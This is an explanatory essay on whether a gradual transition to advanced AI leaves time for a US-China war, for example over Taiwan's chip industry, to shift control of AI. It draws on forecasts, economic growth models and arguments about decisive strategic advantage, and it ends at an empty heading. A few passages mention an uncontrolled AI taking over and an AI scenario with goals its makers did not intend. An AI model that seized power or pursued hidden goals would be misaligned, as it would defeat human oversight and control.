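# Whether a slow transition to advanced AI gives time for major conflict to alter its outcome

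## What a slow transition is, and how a conflict could change its outcome

Suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work gradually, over about twenty years, and that a war between the United States and China breaks out in the eighth year. By then, machines write most software and handle much office paperwork, while people still run hospitals, building sites and armies. A few American companies own the best AI systems, but their chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, where the fighting is. By the end of the remaining twelve years, the states and companies that led before the war may control the finished technology, or the war may have shifted control to others.

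If the same process had taken two years, there would have been little time for a war to change its outcome. Writers on AI disagree about how much a conflict could change the outcome even over twenty years, and part of the disagreement is about how long the transition will last.

### Slow and fast transitions

A slow transition takes ten years or more to get from today's AI to systems that can do nearly all economically valuable work. A fast transition takes a few years or less, and one that takes six or seven years shares features of both. A system counts as able to do a job only if it can be used for that job in practice, so a model that passes medical examinations but that no hospital can use on its wards would not qualify.

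Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Either could arrive before the transition ends, because much valuable work is physical. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that progress on physical tasks lagged behind progress on cognitive ones, and that impressive robot demonstrations often relied on a remote human operator. AGI could therefore arrive early in a slow transition.

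People dispute whether AGI has already arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested in September 2026 that people may look back on the company's model GPT-6 Astra as the moment AGI was created. Astra had scored 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles using software scaffolding that rival developers cannot use, and 62.7% using neutral scaffolding. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

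A transition may be slow for any of three reasons, and a war would bear on each of them differently.

Capabilities themselves may improve slowly. Negele and colleagues describe 2025 models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. The models were weak at work that needed tacit knowledge or long planning. If such gaps take decades to close, the most important systems will not yet exist when the war starts, so no army can seize them. The war can still affect the means of building them, above all compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems).

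Capable systems may also exist but spread slowly through the economy. Negele and colleagues report that early surveys of AI agents in office work gave mixed results, and some of the companies that saw no benefit blamed their own disorganized data. Copyright lawsuits and worries about child safety add to the delay. The systems that will one day do most of the work may therefore already be on a company's servers in the eighth year. In that case, the war comes too late to determine who invents them, but it can still determine who owns them, who may use them and which armed forces adopt them first.

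Finally, governments may deliberately slow development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a plan for this in its AI 2040 proposal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the group's members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A slowdown of this kind lasts only as long as the agreement does. A war between the parties would probably end the agreement, and development might then speed up during the fighting.

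### What a conflict can change

Here, "outcome" means which states, companies or people control advanced AI, and on what terms. The terms can matter as much as who has control. For example, a company that owns a system on paper may control it outright, or may run it under a licence that its government can withdraw at any time.

Conflict can change the outcome by destroying inputs, transferring ownership, altering the relationship between state and company, or speeding up or slowing down development.

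A war over Taiwan is an example of how conflict could destroy the inputs to AI development. Both American and Chinese developers depend on chips from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a shooting war would wreck much of the island's chipmaking, and it cites two very different estimates of the damage. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps fifteen years. If everyone lost equally, AI would be delayed but control of it would not shift, so the effect on control depends on who loses more. The United States would keep TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel can make, while China would keep domestic factories that a war would disrupt less but whose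 chips are not yet competitive. The post leaves open which side would come out ahead and presents its reasoning as mostly speculation.

Ownership can change through capture, but this may yield little in the chip industry. Much of TSMC's edge reportedly comes from what its engineers know, and an occupying power would struggle to win their cooperation. Bargaining might transfer more. Under a blockade, or as part of a peace deal, Washington might loosen its export controls or even give China access to the technology of TSMC or ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the circuits. According to the same post, a government with little interest in AGI might not see this as much of a concession.

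A war can also shift control of advanced AI without damaging or capturing anything, by changing what a state demands of the companies on its soil. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that in America, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. They see two ways the government could still obtain what these companies develop. It could buy strategic capabilities from firms that stay independent, or it could become much more closely entwined with the firms. It has shown interest in buying through military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Foreign governments may assume close ties where few exist. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, a private firm's Go-playing program,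 as an extension of American state power.

A conflict could slow AI development or speed it up. Lost chips and mutual sabotage slow everybody down, but wartime alarm might lead governments to start secret crash programmes with little room for safety research. A change of pace can affect who controls advanced AI because leads change over time. A five-year delay gives followers time to catch up, while a sudden push favours whoever has the most compute when it begins.

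Any of the four effects can follow from a war, whatever its cause. An unrelated war is one that breaks out during the transition for reasons other than AI. A Chinese attempt to take Taiwan for the sake of unification would be an example. The war over AI that writers discuss most is preventive war, which a state begins now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that most AI forecasts consider only wars over AI. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a fast transition, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan purely in response to America's advantage in compute.

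The cause of a war affects its targets and timing. A state fighting over AI will target chip factories and data centres. In an unrelated war, any damage to them may be incidental, and according to the post, Chinese factories would have a good chance of surviving. An unrelated war can also start while political leaders still give AI little attention. But leaders who began fighting over territory could realise partway through how valuable AI is, and then attack chip factories.

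### Until when a conflict can matter

The window is the period when an action can still change who ends up in control. It closes when somebody reaches a position that nobody else can reverse. The standard candidate for such a position is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Because the advantage must last, a state that could dictate terms for three years, until its rivals caught up, would not have a decisive one.

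Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that AI can give anyone such a lead, mainly because of the risk of retaliation. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a rival's counter-attack below an unacceptably disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to be met at once. They also note that rivals might expect an American lead to be temporary, because they would either catch up in AI or gain strategic advantages elsewhere.

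In the twenty-year example, suppose that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage in the sixth year. The war in the eighth year then comes too late to change who is in control, even though most of the automation is still to come. If no one has gained such an advantage by the eighth year, the war can matter a great deal. If no one ever gains one, the outcome always remains open to change, so a later event can also undo whatever the war decides. A slow transition therefore does not guarantee many years in which a conflict could change the outcome, because that period ends when the first irreversible position appears, which could be long before machines do most of the work.

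### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Models have since reached the limit of what the test can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant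 to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

A long time horizon does not directly show that AI can do people's jobs. The tasks used to measure it come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. The human times are based on how long a new hire or outside contractor would take, which is longer than somebody familiar with the project would need. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and it found that models do worse on messier tasks.

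New evidence of acceleration appeared on 5 November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which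 would make later progress look faster by comparison.

In response, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By 10 November, all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will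 arrive before 2028.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. The METR assessment was the largest single influence on them, so they depend partly on its undisclosed evidence. And less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer, so the model may be wrong again, in either direction.

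Others who take the danger seriously are more cautious about dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. But the article describes such fears as an outlier even in his circle, where most people think in terms of a few years.

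The sharpest challenge to the fast forecasts comes from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI for real work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the models handled tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and around nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap of that size does not by itself imply a slow transition, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly three years at the old rate of one every seven months. Naam's case rests more on his finding that the length of real tasks the models could handle at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. That is significant if it continues, but five months is a short period.

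Other estimates extend later. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues considered 2030 to 2040 a plausible period for AGI to arrive, though they said it could come earlier and that substantial uncertainty remained. They wrote before METR's findings at Anthropic were available.

Counted from 2026, a slow transition ends in 2036 or later. Negele and colleagues give a range for AGI that includes years before and after 2036, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts are almost a decade earlier than that year. Even if AGI arrives early, it is unclear how long the rest of the work, much of it physical, would take. On present evidence, the transition could be either fast or slow.

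## The view that a long transition leaves the outcome open to war

On this view, today's leaders in AI cannot count on controlling the finished technology, because a slow transition leaves time for a war that could end their lead. Two independent arguments support this view. The exposure argument is that a longer transition leaves more time for a war to start for reasons unrelated to AI. The ambiguity argument is that states approaching AGI cannot tell how close their rivals are, and that this uncertainty may itself lead to war.

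### More years, more chances of war

The exposure argument is that a longer transition is more likely to include a war, even if AI does not make war more likely in any given year. The hazard rate of a war is the chance per year that it breaks out, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant at h, the chance of at least one war in T years is $1-(1-h)^T$. If the rate for a war between the United States and China were 2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of war would be about 4% over a two-year transition, 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty.

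*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* applies this reasoning to Taiwan. China is building invasion barges that resemble the floating harbours the Allies used in Normandy, and it practises landings with civilian ferries. It also exercises around the island so often that an exercise could quickly become a blockade. The Chinese military hopes to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, its centenary. Xi Jinping, who was 72 at the time of writing, may want unification as his legacy. These motives don't depend on AI, and neither do the triggers that commenters add, such as a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan or a new Taiwanese attempt to build nuclear weapons.

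The author objects that forecasters leave war out, but does not claim that one is probable. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention conflict, and in another scenario China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development. The author accepts that a model may omit outside shocks, but wants forecasters to state the omission, estimate how likely the shocks are and make separate forecasts for AI progress during a war. The omission mattered little when many people expected a sudden take-off around 2027, because an unrelated war had hardly any time to start first. By the time of the post, the AI Futures Project's new model, under one forecaster's median settings, had a date of 2034 for superintelligence, which left much more time for a war to start.

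That premise has weakened because the AI Futures Project has since brought its forecasts forward. Even at the time, one of the group's forecasters objected that the post made their expectations sound later than they were. The author corrected the text and conceded that anyone confident of being well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight. That now includes the group itself. The argument remains relevant for anyone who expects the transition to last until 2036 or beyond.

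The post's own evidence also suggests that the hazard rate is not constant. Chinese leaders may believe that they have a few good years before slower growth and a demographic crisis reduce their country's power relative to America's. If so, most of the risk would fall early, and lengthening the transition from two years to eight would add a lot of risk, much more than lengthening it from ten to twenty.

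Wars elsewhere can also affect the balance around Taiwan. In May 2026 the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for the island because it was worried about its munitions stocks during its conflict with Iran, according to X-Risk Daily's *US pauses $14bn Taiwan arms sale amid Iran conflict* (2026). A forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, describes a more extreme case, in which a war over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran, and China gains control of the island. Economic warfare then bursts an American AI bubble, and China's AI industry leads the world by 2030 or earlier. The post presents this as one possible future and gives no probability. A commenter replies that the collapse of trade between the United States and China, and attacks on each other's power grids, would delay AI in both countries.

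However large, a war would change who controls AI only if it delayed one side more than the other and that side failed to recover before the transition ended. A longer transition makes war more likely but also gives the side that loses ground more time to rebuild. If war came in the eighth year of a twenty-year transition, the 20-month setback to Taiwan's chip industry in one estimate might have no remaining effect by the end, while the fifteen-year slump in the other would outlast the transition.

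The illustrative 33% chance of war is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of a war changing the outcome. If one war in four shifted the lead, and half of those shifts lasted, the chance of a war changing the outcome would be about 4%. Those fractions are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the exposure argument depends on them as much as on the chance of war.

A war that favours neither side could still affect the outcome by removing one side's lead. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers how an invasion would affect the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which the leading American developer slows down after discovering that its AI has goals its makers did not intend. A developer that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. If the loss of Taiwanese chips left America and China with about the same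 amount of compute, neither would have that lead, and both might race on with systems they could not control.

### Not knowing how far a rival has got

In the exposure argument, AI does not cause the war, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about AI is a cause of conflict. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), which RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties may come sooner. She thinks the most dangerous time is this interim, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", rather than the arrival of AGI itself.

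She argues first that governments could count a rival's missiles but find its progress in AI hard to assess, because that progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Commercial developers also do much of the most advanced work, and their timelines and incentives can differ from their governments'. This makes it harder for a state to signal its intentions, since its companies may be doing something else.

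Kreps then discusses the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. When one state acts to protect itself, it can make other states feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst and build up their own. The first state responds in the same way. Each side increasingly fears that waiting will mean facing a stronger enemy, and at some point striking early can look rational. Even if nobody decides to attack, a misread signal or a company's misstep can turn a standoff into a larger crisis.

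Her historical example is the early nuclear age. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, with several near misses but no nuclear war. This suggests that uncertainty may have contributed to the crises, but it does not isolate uncertainty as the cause. The two sides also disagreed about who should govern Berlin and Korea, and would have done so even with perfect information.

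Her claim that AI progress is hard to observe has better support. Anthropic, for example, redacted material from METR's assessment. If the American public cannot check how fast an American company is advancing, Chinese officials who rely on public information cannot either.

Kreps therefore concludes, unusually, that a faster race could be safer, as long as the competitors can follow one another's progress. She has moderate transparency in mind, in which governments and rival companies would see test results, the scale of training and some disclosures about models, while designs and training data could stay secret. A faster race would shorten the ambiguous period. AGI could then reduce misunderstanding further, because governments could use it to forecast the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade or the chance that a proxy conflict escalates. Each country would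 run its own system but could adopt common testing protocols and output formats. If the forecasts agreed even partly, diplomats would have a shared starting point.

However, a faster transition need not be more transparent. If racing cut the ambiguous period from twenty years to four, the total risk would fall only if the risk per year rose less than about fivefold. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, holds that haste is itself destabilising, and the volume's editors suggest that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely.

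A slow transition that rivals could observe would also remove much of the ambiguity. Kreps worries that a slower transition might instead produce a patchwork of opaque "almost-AGIs", built in secret and without shared standards. But secrecy would cause most of the harm in that scenario, so her argument is stronger against secrecy than against slowness.

States also have ways to reduce the uncertainty. Kreps lists compute tracking, open hardware audits and energy-use measurements, which could give evidence of restraint without intrusive inspections. She adds that openly released models allow independent auditing. These tools cover only part of the problem, since a data centre's electricity use indicates roughly how much computing it does but not what the resulting model can do. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally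 identical, so full verification would require access to a state's military and economic secrets.

States also have an incentive to stay secretive, because one that opens up while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage. Kreps accepts that China might prefer secrecy for this reason, and she proposes small, verifiable steps in response. If this works, a long transition gives states more time to take such steps, and the ambiguity could end before the transition does.

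Better information would not always calm a rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A government might attack if it mistakenly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it, and accurate information could prevent that. But if the rival really is close, accurate information would confirm the fear. Transparency therefore works best when the competitors are roughly level, or when the one ahead can reassure the others about how it will use its lead.

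### Whether the rivalry must end with one power on top

An argument from the debate over pausing AI leads to the stronger claim that the contest will probably continue until one party has overwhelming military power. This is called military unipolarity, in which a single state, coalition or AI system has a near-monopoly on force worldwide.

The argument for expecting stable unipolarity is that the alternative, though possible, is unlikely. Hostile great powers would have to keep pointing missiles at each other forever while building better and better AI. Either none of them would ever gain a large enough lead to disarm the others, or any that did would choose not to every time. On this argument, stable unipolarity will probably arrive within the lifetime of people now living.

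Unipolarity could arise if the great powers agreed to give AI systems that they all trust enough military strength to enforce a peace, if one side won a war, or if an AI that no human controls took over. On this view, a race between the United States and China at close to full speed would probably lead to war. Stopping AI development would postpone unipolarity, but the halt could break down, or ordinary wars could produce a lasting hegemony. In the best case, nations would gradually become so friendly that war between them was unthinkable.

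On this view, AI development should pause for a long time once unipolarity arrives, if it has not paused already. A common reason for continuing towards superintelligence is that a rival might get there first, but under unipolarity no rival could. Large numbers of AI systems with roughly expert human ability might be enough to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Because this task is narrow, these systems would not need to be nearly as trustworthy as systems that build safe superintelligent successors. An earlier pause by agreement would still be preferable on this view, with the pause after unipolarity as a last resort.

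A pause before unipolarity exposes the outcome to war more than a pause after it, because rival armies remain in place and a war could still change who is ahead when development resumes. After unipolarity, nobody would be strong enough to fight such a war. Pausing early may well be worth it for safety, but it lengthens the period in which a war could change the outcome.

This view depends heavily on the premise that armed rivalry cannot last, and a famous forecast that relied on a similar idea failed. In "The Future of Mankind", an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and other writers to 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell named three possible futures: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or the unification of the world under a single government. According to The Japan Times (2016), he expected one of the three to happen before the end of the twentieth century, though he allowed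 for something unforeseeable.

Russell had been thinking about how to use the time available ever since the first atomic bombs fell. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote in a letter on 1 September 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. The American monopoly ended in 1949 without such a war. By 2000 there had been neither a third world war nor a world government. Russell had remained pessimistic, writing in *The Last Essay* in 1967 that something like the death of nearly everyone was inevitable if the great powers continued their policies.

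There are several explanations for the failure of Russell's forecast. Politicians on both sides came to see that nobody could win a nuclear war. Bombs became far more powerful after 1950, but nobody built a reliable defence against long-range missiles, and a 1972 treaty limited attempts to build one. Russell may also have been partly unlucky, since a forecast of disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster does not happen. Some people see America's dominance around 2000 as a looser version of the unification he predicted, but Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons, and that dominance has since declined.

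AI could remove the conditions that kept the nuclear balance stable, for instance by making a reliable missile defence possible. Russell's mistake is therefore weak evidence about how a rivalry over AI would end, but better evidence about how long such a rivalry can go unresolved. Hostile powers with weapons that could destroy each other went fifty years without the decisive war or the merger he expected, and a twenty-year transition would be less than half as long.

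## The view that an early lead becomes permanent before war can undo it

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union caught up. A four-year lead in AI might be worth much more, because AI that speeds up research would fit more progress into each year. On this view, whoever is ahead early in the transition could gain a decisive strategic advantage before any war breaks out. This could happen even if progress is gradual, with no sudden leap by any one system.

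### How much a few years could be worth

The best-known version of the argument is *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano to argue that no single project could pull far ahead. Kokotajlo replied that even if the slogan was right, there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

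His evidence comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, those ships were themselves obsolete a decade or so later, and the Dreadnought eventually made their successors obsolete. By "obsolete" he means that one ship of the new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer ones would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He also borrows the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He concludes that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier.

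If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

The examples are better evidence about battles than about conquest. A decisive strategic advantage has to let its holder secure the political outcome it wants and then keep it. A German army sent back to 1910 might have run out of fuel before it conquered Europe. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in technology but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted in Afghanistan.

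Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world combined would surely innovate faster. In his simple model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the biggest private hoard can use the most discoveries, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries.

This argument works only if the leader keeps its advances private. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Spies and entrepreneurs did smuggle early industrial technology out of England despite its efforts to keep it at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project.

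A project that hoards its discoveries gives up the money it could make by selling them. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies already went years without a profit (DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year), so investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. This is less convincing if AI makes the whole economy boom, because investors in such a project would soon be poor compared with those who invested in the boom. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the boom. A company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works.

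Finally, the trailing projects could unite and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form than trade embargoes, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This second point supports the claim that some project wins, but the winner may not be the early leader.

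### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo changed his mind for a reason other than these objections. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a company has hoarded as many ideas as the world used to produce in three years. Once everyone innovates ten times faster, its rivals can match that in about four months. A decisive lead requires thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace, or three years' worth at the new one. The company therefore has a tenth of what it needs, as it did before the speed-up.

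Kokotajlo compares the race to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. This represents a race in which every project relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

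The correction matters most when many companies and countries share in the progress, as they probably would over a transition of ten years or more. It matters less if one actor does much of the work itself. Kokotajlo suggests that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

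### When an economic lead feeds itself

Kokotajlo argued mostly from historical analogy. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), instead models a leading economy and a follower after the arrival of AI that can replace human labour. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead and the follower cannot restore the balance in time. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma takes no position on whether the richer side could turn its wealth into military control.

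The model tracks the gaps between the economies in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Economies use better AI more widely, which produces data and experience that improve it further. Wider use also raises income, which pays for more chips and data centres. Meanwhile, the follower copies the technology and builds its own hardware.

When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations describe the contest:

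$$\dot{x}=\lambda_x x+\beta z \qquad \dot{z}=\rho x+\lambda_z z$$

Here $x$ is the gap in quality and $z$ the gap in use. $\beta$ measures how much use improves the technology, and $\rho$ how much better technology increases use. Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which a gap would change by itself, and it is negative if copying and catch-up would close that gap. When both are negative, the lead grows if $\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$. For example, if each gap would close by itself at 20% a year, $\beta\rho$ must exceed 0.04, so anything above 0.2 for both $\beta$ and $\rho$ is enough. The lead also grows whenever $\lambda_x$ is positive, which means that better AI helps its owner improve AI faster still.

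Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, with head starts of three months to two years and parameter values drawn evenly from wide ranges. The leader's and follower's economies tended back towards parity in 20–24% of runs, almost regardless of the head start. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39–62% of runs, and this was more common with longer head starts and faster investment. In runs where AI improved itself, gaps that large took about ten years on average to appear.

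These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew $\lambda_x$ from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight, or roughly 2,500. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of those runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The result therefore depends mostly on whether a lead in AI makes itself grow, which is the point in dispute. The top of the range assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software progress survives copying.

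He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of restrictions on chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but only 6% of cases with it.

War is outside the model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one that lasts "absent large exogenous shocks", and a major war would be such a shock. A simpler calculation gives some idea of how much it could undo. Suppose the leader's economy starts out 1.5 times as large as the follower's. If they grow at annual rates $g_L$ and $g_F$, the ratio reaches ten after

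$$t=\frac{\ln(10/1.5)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g_L}{1+g_F}\right)}\ \text{years.}$$

The last column of the table shows how many years of relative growth the leader would lose if a war halved its economy and left the follower's intact.

| Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Years to a tenfold gap | Years lost to the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 99 | 36 |
| 10% | 3% | 29 | 11 |
| 30% | 20% | 24 | 9 |
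| 30% | 3% | 8 | 3 |

If the war came in the eighth year, the leader in the top row would fall behind. The leader in the bottom row would still be about five times as large as the follower, and three years later it would be back where it was before the war. The growth gap in the bottom row is close to what Sytsma's hundredfold benchmark requires, since a leader starting from parity would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become a hundred times as large in twenty years.

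The table is based on both economies returning to their prewar growth rates. If the war cut off the leader's supply of chips, for example, and its growth fell to the follower's rate, the gap would stop widening even if the war destroyed little. Lasting damage to the source of growth would matter more than the initial loss of output.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

To control the outcome, a leading country has to outgrow all its rivals, even if they join forces. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether one could. When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more labour, which produces more output, so growth may keep accelerating. In Davidson's simplest version, an economy twice as large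 grows twice as fast, and the largest eventually produces almost everything. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes this harder, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

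No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest example. But if trade stopped and output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading to get favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell it to, say, German manufacturers, and many of the new robots would come from German factories. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales on a huge scale. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the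 most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to shut out authoritarian states.

Members of such a bloc might worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. But a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its own economy from splitting.

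Even an overwhelming economic lead may be temporary, because followers can catch up once technology reaches its limits. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others had the same technology.

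He considers it unlikely, though plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company had $1 trillion worth of machines and that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He estimated that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year, although he later thought more advanced AI might make monthly doubling more plausible.

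Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that people take products apart and imitate them at human speed, so if the leader were advancing 100 times faster than normal, every copy would be obsolete before it was ready. Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too, and that he saw no reason for copying to speed up less than invention. Kokotajlo had been picturing a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a rival whose AI was six months behind might copy too slowly to catch up.

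Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson pointed out that if software progress levelled off while industry took many more years to expand, other countries would soon have AI that was about as good, and time to use it. Kokotajlo expected factories to multiply too quickly for that. A slow transition is closer to the case Davidson described.

Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Davidson also leaves military intervention out of his analysis. So neither argument shows that a lead would survive a war fought before the lead became overwhelming.

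### How large today's leads are

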